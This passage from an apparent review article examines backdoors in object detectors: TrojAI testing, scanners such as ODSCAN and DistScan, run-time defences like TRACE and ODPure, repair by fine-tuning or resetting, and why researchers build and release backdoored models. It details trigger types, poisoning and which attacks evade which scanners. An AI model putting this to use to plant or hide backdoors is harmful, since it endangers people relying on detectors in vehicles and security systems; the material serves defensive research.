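The Purdue group ran these tests on its own scanners. TrojAI's tests, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were stricter. In each round, NIST gave research teams a set of labeled models to practise on and kept two other sets secret. The teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without internet access on one of the secret sets. NIST used the other to check whether a team had tuned its scanner to the leaderboard through repeated submissions.

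Over the whole programme, the testers built 19,264 models for tasks from image classification to text generation, and roughly half contained backdoors. The two object-detection rounds account for 918 of the models. For these, the testers started from public pre-trained detectors and used both synthetic scenes and real photographs. Their triggers could change an object's class, delete its box, move its box or add a false one. Some triggers affected only the object they were on, and others affected every object of a class.

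The testers tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, because the scanners could easily flag ordinary errors as backdoors. This only partly helped. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, and the teams had to build extra filters to remove them.

| Round | Models | ODSCAN's ROC-AUC | Best other ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
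| 10 | COCO only, two designs, two kinds of error | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| 13 | four datasets, three designs, four kinds of error | 0.926 | 0.763 |

Round 10 had a limit of ten minutes per model. According to the final report, the winning entry was a customised version of ODSCAN from the same Purdue group. In Round 13, Purdue beat the next-best entry by a large margin, so a company using another scanner at the time could have expected much worse results. Even this test covered only the kinds of backdoors the teams had practised on.

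Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach across the TrojAI programme, especially as the models grew. The teams had to do significant work each time they adapted a method to another kind of AI. TrojAI left out backdoors that change a model's architecture, because a buyer can find these fairly easily. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team to test models before deployment. They also recommend combining scans with monitoring during use and checks on where data and models come from, rather than relying on any single safeguard.

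### Natural Trojans

The programme also found that models often contain "natural" Trojans, accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors. An attacker who discovers one may be able to exploit it like a planted backdoor.

A scanner cannot reliably tell a planted backdoor from a natural weakness. For example, ODSCAN's search on one TrojAI model produced a patch that made the model identify one class of traffic sign as another in 60% of the images. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the two signs look alike and the patch covered part of the sign. Such a result is a false alarm only if the aim is to catch a dishonest supplier. Reese and colleagues conclude that scanners can also help find and fix safety flaws nobody planted.

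### Attacks that affect the whole scene

ODSCAN looks for a trigger that acts near an object and turns one class into another. Zhang and colleagues' scene-level attacks do not fit this description, because SPONGE fills the image with false objects of many classes and BLINDING hides objects regardless of class.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, published in August 2026, describes a test of ODSCAN on these two attacks and on Chan and colleagues' global misclassification. ODSCAN classified every model as clean in all twelve combinations of attack, dataset and detector. Half the models in each combination had a backdoor, so its accuracy was 50%.

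For global misclassification, this result contradicts Cheng and colleagues, who reported 95% to 100% accuracy on 60 models trained on synthetic traffic scenes. The later test used photographs from VOC and COCO and a wider range of triggers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, ODSCAN worked well in NIST's hidden tests, so it may have been set up badly if it found nothing here. The researchers used the published settings and also tried more than three times as many search steps, without success. There is no competing result for SPONGE and BLINDING, and ODSCAN's design gives good reason to expect it to fail on them. The researchers did not test Django, but it assumes a particular victim class, so it is equally unsuited to these attacks.

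### DistScan

The same paper introduces DistScan, which examines the weak guesses that a detector makes on clean images before NMS, rather than searching for a trigger. A detector trained on many people and few dogs normally makes more "person" guesses than "dog" guesses, roughly in line with its training data. Implanting a backdoor disturbs this balance, even when no trigger is present. This can happen even if the backdoor meets its first condition, which requires normal behaviour only in the final detections.

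The inspector needs the number of training annotations for each class, a few hundred clean images at most for VOC-sized tests and somewhat more for COCO, and access to the predictions before NMS, but not to the weights. The steps are:

1. Prepare the clean images. For YOLOv5, these are whole photographs chosen at random. For Faster R-CNN, they are crops of equal size that each show one object, with ten crops per class, because its second stage learns from regions and not from whole scenes.
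2. Run the detector and collect all its predictions before NMS, discarding only those with a score below 0.0005.
3. Count the predictions for each class over all the images, and divide by the total to get a distribution, P.
4. Divide the number of training annotations for each class by their total to get a second distribution, Q.
5. Measure the gap between P and Q, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

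The measure of the gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common.

Suppose a detector's training data contained 6,000 people, 3,000 cars and 1,000 dogs, so Q is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). A detector without a backdoor makes 100,000 predictions on the clean images, of which 58,000 are "person", 31,000 "car" and 11,000 "dog". Its P is (0.58, 0.31, 0.11), and the divergence is about 0.00035.

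A second detector has a backdoor that turns every object into a person. On the same clean images, it makes 80,000 "person", 15,000 "car" and 5,000 "dog" predictions, so P is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and M is (0.70, 0.225, 0.075). The first sum is 0.1541 − 0.0877 − 0.0292, or about 0.037, and the second is −0.1334 + 0.1245 + 0.0415, or about 0.033. The divergence is half their total, 0.035, about a hundred times the value for the detector without a backdoor. A threshold of 0.01 would separate the two.

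These numbers are invented, but the direction of the shift matches what the researchers saw. Backdoors with a target class made that class more frequent among the predictions, and disappearance backdoors made the hidden class less frequent. SPONGE and BLINDING shifted the frequencies of many classes at once.

### How far to trust DistScan's results

The main test used 288 models. For each combination of dataset and detector, there were 18 clean models and 18 for each of the three scene-level attacks. The table gives the accuracy in percent, and each figure is based on 36 models.

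| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| BLINDING | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 94.4 |
| Global misclassification | 100 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 |

The average is 96.99%. The only other scanner in the comparison that found anything, module inconsistency analysis, works only on two-stage detectors and averaged 68.5% on Faster R-CNN.

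A buyer should expect accuracy below 97%, because the researchers set the threshold to whatever value gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. A buyer with one suspicious detector cannot do that, but could train several clean detectors and set the threshold just above their scores, which the paper also considers. The ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, so the scores separate clean and backdoored detectors well for these attacks.

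Other settings matter a lot for Faster R-CNN. On COCO, doubling the minimum score from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%, and using whole photographs instead of crops lowered it to 68.5%. The researchers compared these settings on the same models they used in the main test, which probably makes the results look even better. It is unclear whether the same values would suit a detector of another design.

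The test models also had unusually strong backdoors, because the researchers kept only those whose mAP fell below 5% on triggered images. Many of the attacks described earlier are weaker. In a further test with 360 models, the researchers added YOLOv8, DETR and the other three attacks from Chan and colleagues. DistScan clearly outperformed ODSCAN, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.58. But a score of 0.87 means that if one clean model and one backdoored model are picked at random, the clean one will be rated more suspicious about one time in eight.

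DistScan also depends on accurate class counts. Some suppliers publish these counts without releasing the images. But if a supplier has since fine-tuned the detector on a different mix of objects, the detector could appear to have shifted even if it has no backdoor.

### When backdoored models are rare

In its main test, ODSCAN flagged 95.3% of the backdoored models and 5.9% of the clean ones, and 123 of its 131 alarms (94%) were correct. About half the models in TrojAI were backdoored. In practice, backdoored models are probably far rarer, so at the same error rates a smaller share of alarms would be correct.

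If a repository held 10,000 detectors and one in a thousand had a backdoor, ODSCAN would, at the same rates, flag 9 or 10 of the 10 backdoored detectors and about 587 of the 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored detectors, but if it were one in a hundred, about 14% of the alarms would be correct.

A scan is still useful under these conditions. A detector that passes has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. The scan also reduces the number of detectors that need closer inspection from 10,000 to about 600. A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce it to about 44, including 9 of the 10 backdoored detectors, but only if the two scanners made their mistakes independently. They might not, because a natural Trojan could easily set off both.

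The estimate also depends on knowing the false-positive rate, which takes many clean models to measure. In most of its tests, DistScan raised no false alarms on 18 clean detectors. A scanner that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 18.

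## Stopping the trigger at run time and repairing the model

Scanning a detector before use does not catch every backdoor, and an owner who finds one may still want to keep the model. In either case, defenders can reject suspicious images, clean images before the detector processes them, or remove the backdoor from the model's weights. Removal has to work only once, but rejecting and cleaning leave the backdoor in place, so they have to work on every image for as long as the model is in use.

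### Detector Cleanse

Chan and colleagues published a defence called Detector Cleanse along with their four attacks. It rejects images suspected of containing a trigger at run time. If a trigger forces the class "person", the detector should keep reporting a person even with another picture blended over the trigger. But blending part of a dog into an ordinary car spreads the probabilities over several classes.

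Detector Cleanse measures this spread with entropy, which for class probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities become more even. The method works as follows:

1. Cut 100 objects out of clean annotated images, which may come from a different dataset than the detector's own.
2. Run the detector on the incoming image, and blend each of the 100 cut-outs into each box it returns.
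3. Calculate the entropy of the box's class probabilities for each of the 100 blends, and take the average.
4. Reject the image if the average for any box lies outside the range m − Δ to m + Δ. The position of that box shows where the trigger probably is.

The defender estimates m, the normal entropy, from clean objects and sets Δ to about two standard deviations. Chan and colleagues used m = 0.51 and Δ = 0.3, which gives a normal range of 0.21 to 0.81. In a detector with three classes, blending might leave a real car with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, for a normal entropy of 0.54. A phantom person might keep probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.16. A trigger that hides people works against the features of a real person, so a box that survives might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for an entropy of 1.57. Detector Cleanse would reject the last two because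 their entropies fall outside the range.

Chan and colleagues tested the method with Faster R-CNN on 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images. The method correctly classified 91.0% of the images for generation attacks, 88.6% for regional misclassification, 87.3% for disappearance and 82.6% for global misclassification. An adapted version of STRIP, an older method for image classifiers, accepted at least 30% of the triggered images when set to reject 5% of the clean ones.

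For generation, the paper reports that Detector Cleanse accepted 4.1% of triggered images and rejected 4.9% of clean ones. With equal numbers of each, those rates would give an accuracy of 95.5%, but the reported accuracy is 91.0%. If the accuracy is right, the error rates are probably shares of all 1,000 images, and the true rates are twice as high.

Most of the misclassifications the method missed involved a false box with low confidence. Disappearance is a more basic problem, because the method examines the boxes the detector returns, and a person who goes entirely undetected has no box.

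*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for Detector Cleanse. On COCO, its average ROC-AUC over seven attacks was between 0.63 and 0.66, depending on the detector, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.67, the same as a defender would get by rejecting every image if half of them contained a trigger. The original code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version, which may explain part of the difference. They also object that the method requires knowledge of the attack, but Chan and colleagues' rule uses the same range for all four attacks.

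### TRACE

The same 2025 paper introduces TRACE, which needs only the detector's final output. It changes the image in two ways, one suited to triggers that add false detections and the other to triggers that hide objects.

The test for false detections works because detectors rely on an object's surroundings. A car scores higher on a road than in the sky, whereas a trigger that the detector has learned to classify as a person scores high anywhere. TRACE blends the image with 30 unrelated background photographs, one at a time and faintly enough to leave the objects visible, and measures how much each object's confidence varies. For example, a real car that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three backgrounds has a variance of 0.06, while a trigger that scores 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 has a variance of less than 0.0001.

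Some real objects are just as stable. Stop signs, for example, all look alike, so a detector recognises them against almost any background. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores those that match closely. It then uses the lowest variance among the remaining objects as the score for the whole image.

To find a trigger that hides objects, TRACE pastes small pictures of a stop sign at random positions in the image and repeats this 50 times. In a clean image, the detector recognises the sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply, and when the sign covers the trigger, the hidden object may reappear. Both effects make the detector's output vary more between positions.

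TRACE combines the two measurements into one score:

score = σ(variation when the stop sign moves) − σ(lowest variance across backgrounds)

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts each value to a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image probably contains a trigger, and the defender rejects any image that scores above a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested TRACE on 42 backdoored models. The table gives the ROC-AUC on COCO for four of the seven attacks.

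| Attack | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.913 | 0.825 | 0.770 |
| Disappearance of one class | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| Disappearance of any object | 0.868 | 0.790 | 0.842 |
| Two ordinary objects together as the trigger | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.750 |

TRACE did far better than Detector Cleanse and four methods adapted from image classification. It was weakest when two ordinary objects together formed the trigger. The paper's *Supplementary Material* attributes this to the fact that the person or umbrella in the trigger is also a normal part of the scene. The supplement also states that every backdoor in the tests had an ASR above 90%. Weaker backdoors may be harder to spot.

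As with model scanners, false alarms are a practical problem because triggers are rare. At 30 frames per second, a method that wrongly rejects 5% of clean frames raises about three false alarms every two seconds. A system could wait for several alarms in a row, but a method that wrongly rejects one frame is likely to reject neighbouring frames too.

TRACE is also slow for a moving vehicle. With 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, the detector processes 80 altered copies of each image. At 5.1 milliseconds per image, the speed reported earlier for YOLOv5 on a fast graphics card, this takes about 0.4 seconds, while a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds. Processing several copies at once would shorten the delay. A fixed camera at a building entrance could tolerate the delay more easily.

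### ODPure

Rejecting an image leaves the system without detections, possibly just when someone is standing in front of the car. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, tried to recover the correct detections instead. Their method assumes that noise or blur affects a trigger more erratically than a real object. Some kinds of damage disable the trigger and others barely affect it, whereas real objects become harder to detect in a more uniform way. ODPure does the following:

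1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage at three strengths. These include noise, blur, artificial snow and fog, and JPEG compression.
2. Restore each copy with a pretrained image-restoration model. One part of the model removes noise, and another, based on the image generator Stable Diffusion, adds back sharp edges and texture.
3. Run the detector on all 45 restored copies and collect the boxes.
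4. For each class, group boxes that lie close together. Discard any box that does not belong to a group of about ten or more.
5. Keep the box with the highest confidence from each group.

ODPure measures the distance between two boxes as 1 minus their IoU, plus a small term for how far apart their centres are. It treats the boxes as neighbours if the total is at most 0.5. In the first section's example, the detector's box around the person had an IoU of 0.57 with the annotator's, and its centre was 10 pixels too far right and 20 too low. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, their distance is 0.43 + 0.03 = 0.46, so ODPure would treat them as neighbours.

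A phantom person who appears in six of the 45 copies cannot form a group, so the final output leaves them out. A real person hidden by a trigger reappears in the output if the detector finds them at about the same place in ten or more copies.

The table shows COCO results in percent, with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Clean mAP is the backdoored detector's score on images without a trigger when ODPure is not applied.

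| Attack and detector | Clean mAP | Triggered: mAP / ASR | After ODPure: mAP / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, YOLOv5 | 52.8 | 0.4 / 94.6 | 52.0 / 1.5 |
| Misclassification, Faster R-CNN | 49.7 | 6.3 / 91.9 | 47.0 / 16.3 |
| Disappearance, YOLOv5 | 54.0 | 52.4 / 99.9 | 54.1 / 25.4 |
| Disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 50.9 | 50.3 / 81.7 | 51.4 / 28.0 |
| Generation, YOLOv5 | 53.0 | 52.8 / 99.8 | 54.4 / 0.0 |
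| Generation, Faster R-CNN | 48.9 | 49.1 / 95.4 | 49.5 / 0.0 |

Against misclassification attacks on YOLOv5, ODPure raised the mAP from 0.4% to 52.0%, less than a point below the clean score, and cut the ASR to 1.5%. ZIP, a cleaning method designed for image classifiers, reduced the ASR to 2.8% but left an mAP of only 30.6%. ODPure also removed every phantom object. It did worse against disappearance attacks, where the detectors still missed about a quarter of the people with a trigger. Some of these misses may have come from damage to the image, which can make small or distant people hard to detect.

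Zeng and colleagues do not report a separate score for cleaned images that never had a trigger, although a deployed system would mostly process such images. The generation tests offer a rough substitute, because a phantom leaves the real objects visible. In these tests, the mAP after cleaning ranged from 2.3 points below the clean score, for Faster R-CNN on VOC, to 1.8 points above it, for YOLOv5 on VOC. Zeng and colleagues think the gains come from the restoration model, which also repairs flaws in the original photographs. The loss on clean images therefore seems small, but it needs a direct test.

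Restoration was essential, since without it the ASR for disappearance on YOLOv5 and COCO was still 94.5%. Using all 45 copies mattered less. The ASR was 30.0% with only the most effective kind of damage, compared with 25.4% for the full method. But Zeng and colleagues chose that kind after measuring its effect on the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on one RTX 3090 graphics card, almost all of it on restoration. A car at 50 km/h travels 208 metres in that time, so it could not use ODPure to decide when to brake. Zeng and colleagues hope to cut the number of restoration steps by a factor of ten. If the processing time fell by the same factor, the car would still travel about 21 metres before ODPure finished, and the camera would have recorded another 45 frames.

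The ODPure paper suggests using the method for offline safety audits and for cleaning datasets. One graphics card could process 5,760 images a day, or just over three minutes of video at 30 frames per second. An operator could therefore run ODPure on a sample of recorded frames and look for those whose detections change. TRACE and ODPure are both less reliable against an attacker who anticipates them.

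Cleaning images with less computation has not worked well. Dunnett and colleagues JPEG-compressed triggered images before passing them to detectors with a BadDet+ backdoor. Stronger compression weakened the backdoor somewhat but also lowered accuracy on clean images. Even at the compression setting that worked best against misclassification attacks, the attack success rate stayed above 60%.

### Fine-tuning

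A repair changes the detector itself, most simply by fine-tuning it on clean images in the hope that this removes the backdoor. Chan and colleagues took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. The table compares the ASR (in percent) on COCO before fine-tuning with the ASR on VOC afterwards.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN: before / after | YOLOv3: before / after |
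|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4 / 93.8 | 95.8 / 92.1 |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8 / 18.1 | 59.4 / 17.6 |
| Global misclassification | 47.4 / 13.9 | 48.5 / 14.5 |
| Disappearance | 80.0 / 63.0 | 57.4 / 50.9 |

Fine-tuning barely affected the generation backdoor, which depends only on recognising the trigger. The disappearance backdoor also survived well. The ASR for misclassification dropped sharply, but Chan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. VOC's television class, for example, also includes computer monitors and laptops. The trigger made the model label only 5% of the objects in this class as people, compared with 38% of cars. Fine-tuning may therefore not have erased the backdoor, and the ASR might have stayed higher on COCO images.

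Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned traffic-sign detectors on far fewer images. They used 50 or 100 clean images for each detector, about 2% or 4% of the clean training data, and repeated every test ten times with different random images. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that aims to find weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

Before fine-tuning, BadDet+ made between 84% and 98% of triggered signs disappear, depending on the detector and the trigger's placement. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, but the ASR stayed above 40% in most cases, even with 100 images and the second training method. Those detectors still missed too many triggered signs to be safe to use.

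Among backdoors that cause misclassification, the older BadDet generally survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS. An attacker who only alters training data can therefore leave a backdoor at least as hard to remove as one made with control over training.

A company could annotate more than a hundred images, but more data alone may not be enough. The generation attack still had an ASR above 90% after Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on VOC2007's roughly 5,000 training images.

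### Resetting part of the detector

Zhang, Liang and Li (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, proposed a stronger repair called module inconsistency analysis. They expect a backdoor to be mainly in one part of the detector, making that part's output inconsistent with the rest. In Faster R-CNN, for example, the first stage may detect an object in a region while the second stage, which contains the backdoor, classifies the region as background.

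The method compares the two stages' scores for each proposed region. It discards small differences, averages the rest and flags the model if the average exceeds a threshold (0.58 in the experiments). It then resets the weights of the most inconsistent part to random values, which should erase what that part learned about the trigger. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images, with random colour changes and left-right flips, so that the reset part relearns its normal task.

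The comparison needs a two-stage detector, so the method does not apply to YOLO or DETR. Zhang, Liang and Li tested it only on disappearance attacks, using four two-stage detectors and COCO's stricter mAP scale. Each cell gives the mAP on clean images, then on triggered ones.

| Detector | Backdoored | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.7 / 8.8 | 28.1 / 14.9 | 28.5 / 28.5 |
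| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 36.7 / 9.5 | 30.8 / 14.9 | 29.1 / 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.3 / 9.8 | 31.3 / 16.4 | 30.1 / 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 38.4 / 10.5 | 32.3 / 17.1 | 31.8 / 31.8 |

On triggered images, the reset detectors scored nearly twice as high as those given ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract's claim of a 90% improvement in backdoor removal appears to come from this relative gain, and does not mean that the method removed 90% of backdoors. The abstract also reports a loss of less than 4% on clean images, but the table shows losses of 5.2 to 7.6 points.

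After the reset, clean and triggered images get identical scores on overall mAP and five further measures, including separate scores for small, medium and large objects. Zhang, Liang and Li take this as proof that the backdoor is gone. But detectors without a backdoor also lose some accuracy on triggered images, as Luo and colleagues' did, so a perfect match on every measure for all four detectors is more likely to be an error in the table. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on the method.

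The method may also be harder to use than the paper suggests. The paper assumes that the defender has only clean images, but its published algorithm for finding the backdoor takes triggered images as input. A buyer who had those would already know something was wrong. Someone who suspected a two-stage detector could still skip the test, reset the detector's second stage and fine-tune it, with a similar loss of accuracy.

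### Pruning and other gaps

Pruning removes neurons that hardly respond to clean images, since some of them may serve only the backdoor. Chan and colleagues considered it impractical because it takes a lot of training, makes some detectors less accurate and requires triggered images. Dunnett and colleagues didn't test it because existing versions are designed for convolutional image classifiers and would need substantial changes to work on detectors with transformers. Zhang, Liang and Li report that Luo and colleagues found neither fine-tuning nor pruning stopped their own disappearance attack. No one has tested whether pruning would remove a BadDet+ backdoor.

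Dunnett and colleagues also did not test adversarial fine-tuning, in which engineers retrain the model on images altered to cause errors. The published tests of TRACE and ODPure do not include BadDet+ either, so it is unclear how well run-time defences would handle one of the strongest disappearance attacks. Dunnett and colleagues know of no repair designed for object detectors that works regardless of architecture, which is also relevant to whether researchers should publish new implantation methods. For now, an owner who finds a backdoor in a one-stage detector would do better to discard the model and train a new one from trusted weights and images.

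## Why researchers build backdoored detectors and what they release

Researchers build backdoored detectors to show that a weakness exists, to test defences and to check the claims of earlier papers. They also use backdoors as hidden marks that help prove who owns a dataset. Only some of this work requires a new attack, and less of it requires an attack stronger than those already published.

### Showing that a weakness exists

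Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a backdoor could make a detector misread signs, and Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that a backdoor could also make a detector report objects that aren't there, mislabel objects or miss them. Both groups needed a new attack because no existing one had these effects. Repeating such a demonstration adds little, so a later attack should show something that defenders had no reason to expect.

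DETOUR is a fairly good example of a stronger attack revealing a risk that an older one missed. Liu and colleagues first tested a version of BadNets, an older attack, on the detector DETR. Averaged over six kinds of error, it succeeded 94.4% of the time when the trigger was in the same position as in training, but only 20.5% of the time when they moved the trigger around the image. DETOUR succeeded 91.4% of the time across all positions, so a defender who had seen only the BadNets results might have been falsely reassured.

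The abstract also claims that DETOUR is 36.62% more effective with the trigger in its usual position. This figure appears to come from comparing DETOUR's 94.2% with the average of three older attacks. Two of them did badly on DETR, but the third, BadNets, did as well as DETOUR.

*CIS-BA*, whose trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, is a more mixed case. The researchers ran Detector Cleanse on 30 triggered images. It flagged 16.7% of them (which would be five images) when the backdoor changed an object's class, and 3.3% (one image) when the backdoor hid the object. *CIS-BA* also describes Django as ineffective against this attack but gives no test result. It argues only that Django searches for a small, fixed pattern and this backdoor has none. That argument is sound, but anyone who knew Django's assumptions could have made it without building an attack. The experiment was still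 necessary to show that a detector can learn such a relation.

The same paper calls attacks tailored to particular settings a promising research direction, and the researchers plan "more advanced attack strategies" as well as defences. Wanting to show that a weakness exists explains this open-ended research only if each new attack reveals a different weakness.

### Making models on which to test defences

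To show that a scanner or a repair works, researchers need models that contain a backdoor, and somebody has to make them. The TrojAI testers made them on a large scale. Reese and colleagues explain that each round was also an experiment, in which the testers systematically varied the models to learn what makes a backdoor hard to find, and they tried to make each round harder than the last.

Researchers rarely need a new attack for this work. TrojAI's detectors made much the same kinds of error as Chan and colleagues' detectors, and the DistScan paper trained its test models with attacks from earlier papers.

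However, the backdoor has to work for the test to be useful. FCOS still found most triggered objects after Luo and colleagues' attack, so testing a repair only on that backdoor would show little about how it handles stronger ones. Dunnett and colleagues offer BadDet+, which hid nearly all triggered objects, as a benchmark for future defences. The need for such a benchmark is a good reason to want a stronger attack for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but a weaker one for YOLOv5, on which plain data poisoning already produced reliable misclassification.

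New kinds of attack can also reveal the limits of a defence. ODSCAN did well on the errors in TrojAI's tests but found none of the scene-level backdoors, SPONGE and BLINDING, in a later test. Without these attacks, its users might have trusted it too widely.

Dunnett and colleagues left it to others to adapt adversarial fine-tuning to detectors. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes up that work and appeared in May, about four months after BadDet+. The timing fits the claim that attack papers encourage defences, but it does not show that BadDet+ led to the later paper.

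### Correcting claims about earlier attacks

Before introducing BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues examine how earlier groups tested their attacks. They find the duplicate boxes in Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack by testing that existing attack with a new measure, the true detection rate (TDR). They also object that MORPHING depends on an extra set of images and on scenes with few objects. None of these criticisms required BadDet+, so the researchers could have published them separately.

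*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) is a paper of that kind, though it deals with image classifiers. It examines the traces that existing attacks leave in the images, in the features a model computes from them and in the model's weights. Common measures of stealth disagree with one another, so a claim that an attack is hard to notice can mislead if it relies on only one. The researchers say they introduced no new attack and made no existing one more effective.

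DETOUR's results could use a similar check. Liu and colleagues report that their DETR without a backdoor scored 53.8 on COCO's stricter mAP scale, whereas Cheng and colleagues' scored 39.9. DETOUR's example images use PASCAL VOC class names, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike", so some of the results may come from that easier dataset. Anyone with the code could probably settle the question quickly, which is a benefit of releasing it.

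### Proving who owns a dataset

Many datasets are free for research but not for commercial use, and their owners have no easy way to enforce the restriction. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the owner put a backdoor into the data before publishing it. A model trained on the data then learns the backdoor, and the owner can test for it without seeing the model's weights.

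*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) gives a formal definition for image classifiers. The owner of N images picks a random set S containing a fraction λ of them. Each image x in S gets a pattern t, written G(x, t), and the label ŷ in place of its true label y. The published dataset is

{(x, y) for images outside S} ∪ {(G(x, t), ŷ) for images in S}

With 50,000 images and λ = 0.01, the owner would alter 500. This is ordinary data poisoning with a different purpose.

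To check a suspicious model, the owner runs it on the same images with and without the pattern and compares its confidence in the class ŷ. *X-Mark* (2026), which adapts the idea to medical images, uses a one-sided paired t-test to decide whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose the pattern raises the confidence by an average of 0.50 over ten images, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then t = 0.50 / (0.30 / √10), or about 5.3. If the pattern had no effect, a value this high would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

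Researchers can create ownership marks without developing new attacks. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) used BadNets and one other published attack, and Li, Zhu and colleagues also used existing methods. *X-Mark*, however, developed its own marks, which leave the labels correct.

According to the survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), the marks often require false labels, which can lower a model's accuracy and may show up in a search for anomalies. The marks also cause wrong classifications by design. *Forging the Unforgeable* examines whether someone else could counterfeit a mark, in which case a positive test would no longer identify the owner.

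This research deals mainly with classifiers, and the drawbacks would be worse in a detector. Even a car maker with permission to use a marked dataset would end up with a backdoored detector, and anyone who learned the pattern could activate the backdoor. Dataset ownership is therefore a poor reason to develop backdoors for detectors that control vehicles.

### What is already public

A skilled programmer may be able to reproduce a published attack from its description alone. Working code saves that effort and lets others repeat the experiments exactly, but it is not always clear whether the code has been released. Dunnett and colleagues write that their benchmarking code is publicly available, but in a footnote to the same sentence they promise to release it once a journal or conference has accepted the paper. When DETOUR appeared in April 2026, Liu and colleagues had only announced a release.

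A function in a maintained toolkit is easier to use than research code because the toolkit's developers have documented it and connected it to common models. Two toolkits contain all four BadDet attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source library that IBM started and later handed to the Linux Foundation. Its notebook *Poisoning using the BadDet Attacks in ART* demonstrates the attacks on sample images. Armory is a platform for testing attacks and defences that the US contractor Two Six Technologies developed.

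Toolkits also spread ways of measuring success. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning* counts an object as having disappeared only if no predicted box overlaps it enough. This is stricter than Dunnett and colleagues' rule, which also counts objects reported under a wrong class. For misclassification, Armory's success rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector assigns to the false class, and it doesn't separately check for a second, correct box. A team that relied on this figure could repeat the mistake the TDR was meant to correct.

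Trained backdoored models take the least work to use, at least for testing a scanner. IARPA wanted outside researchers to have the models from its TrojAI programme, and NIST published sets of them. In May 2025, NIST also listed leftover TrojAI models in the US government's data catalogue. The table shows how many object detectors the testers made.

| Set | Models | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 10 (2022) | 432 | 64 |
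| Round 13 (2023) | 486 | 143 |
| Left over from Round 13 | 1,119 | 310 |

Not all of these detectors have a backdoor. The leftover models, some of which were extras while others missed the programme's targets for accuracy or attack success, outnumber those in the two rounds combined. They are less useful, however, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that they may be poorly trained. Researchers can check the information supplied with each model before deciding whether to use it.

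Reese and colleagues write that the programme's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. They also admit that they involved outside researchers less than they had hoped.

### What researchers write about the risks

In a three-sentence impact statement, Dunnett and colleagues write that it is critical to understand how someone could manipulate detectors, because the problem requires urgent work on defences, and that BadDet+ provides a foundation for this work. The statement does not mention misuse or the release of their code. It supports studying the weakness, but gives no reason for making a working attack public.

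Liu and colleagues write, under the heading "Risk Control", that they plan to release their code "to help reduce potential risks". They expect this to increase transparency, promote responsible use and support security research. The release is the only measure they describe there, and they do not name the risks or propose any limit on who can have the code. Yet the attacker in their scenario uploads a backdoored detector for others to download, and working code would save that attacker time.

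Attack papers on other kinds of model vary just as much. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) acknowledges a risk of misuse but calls it "far outweighed" by the benefits of publication, which lets others develop defences. The researchers cite an earlier work for the full argument and release all their code and data. They do not estimate the risk or the benefit in their statement.

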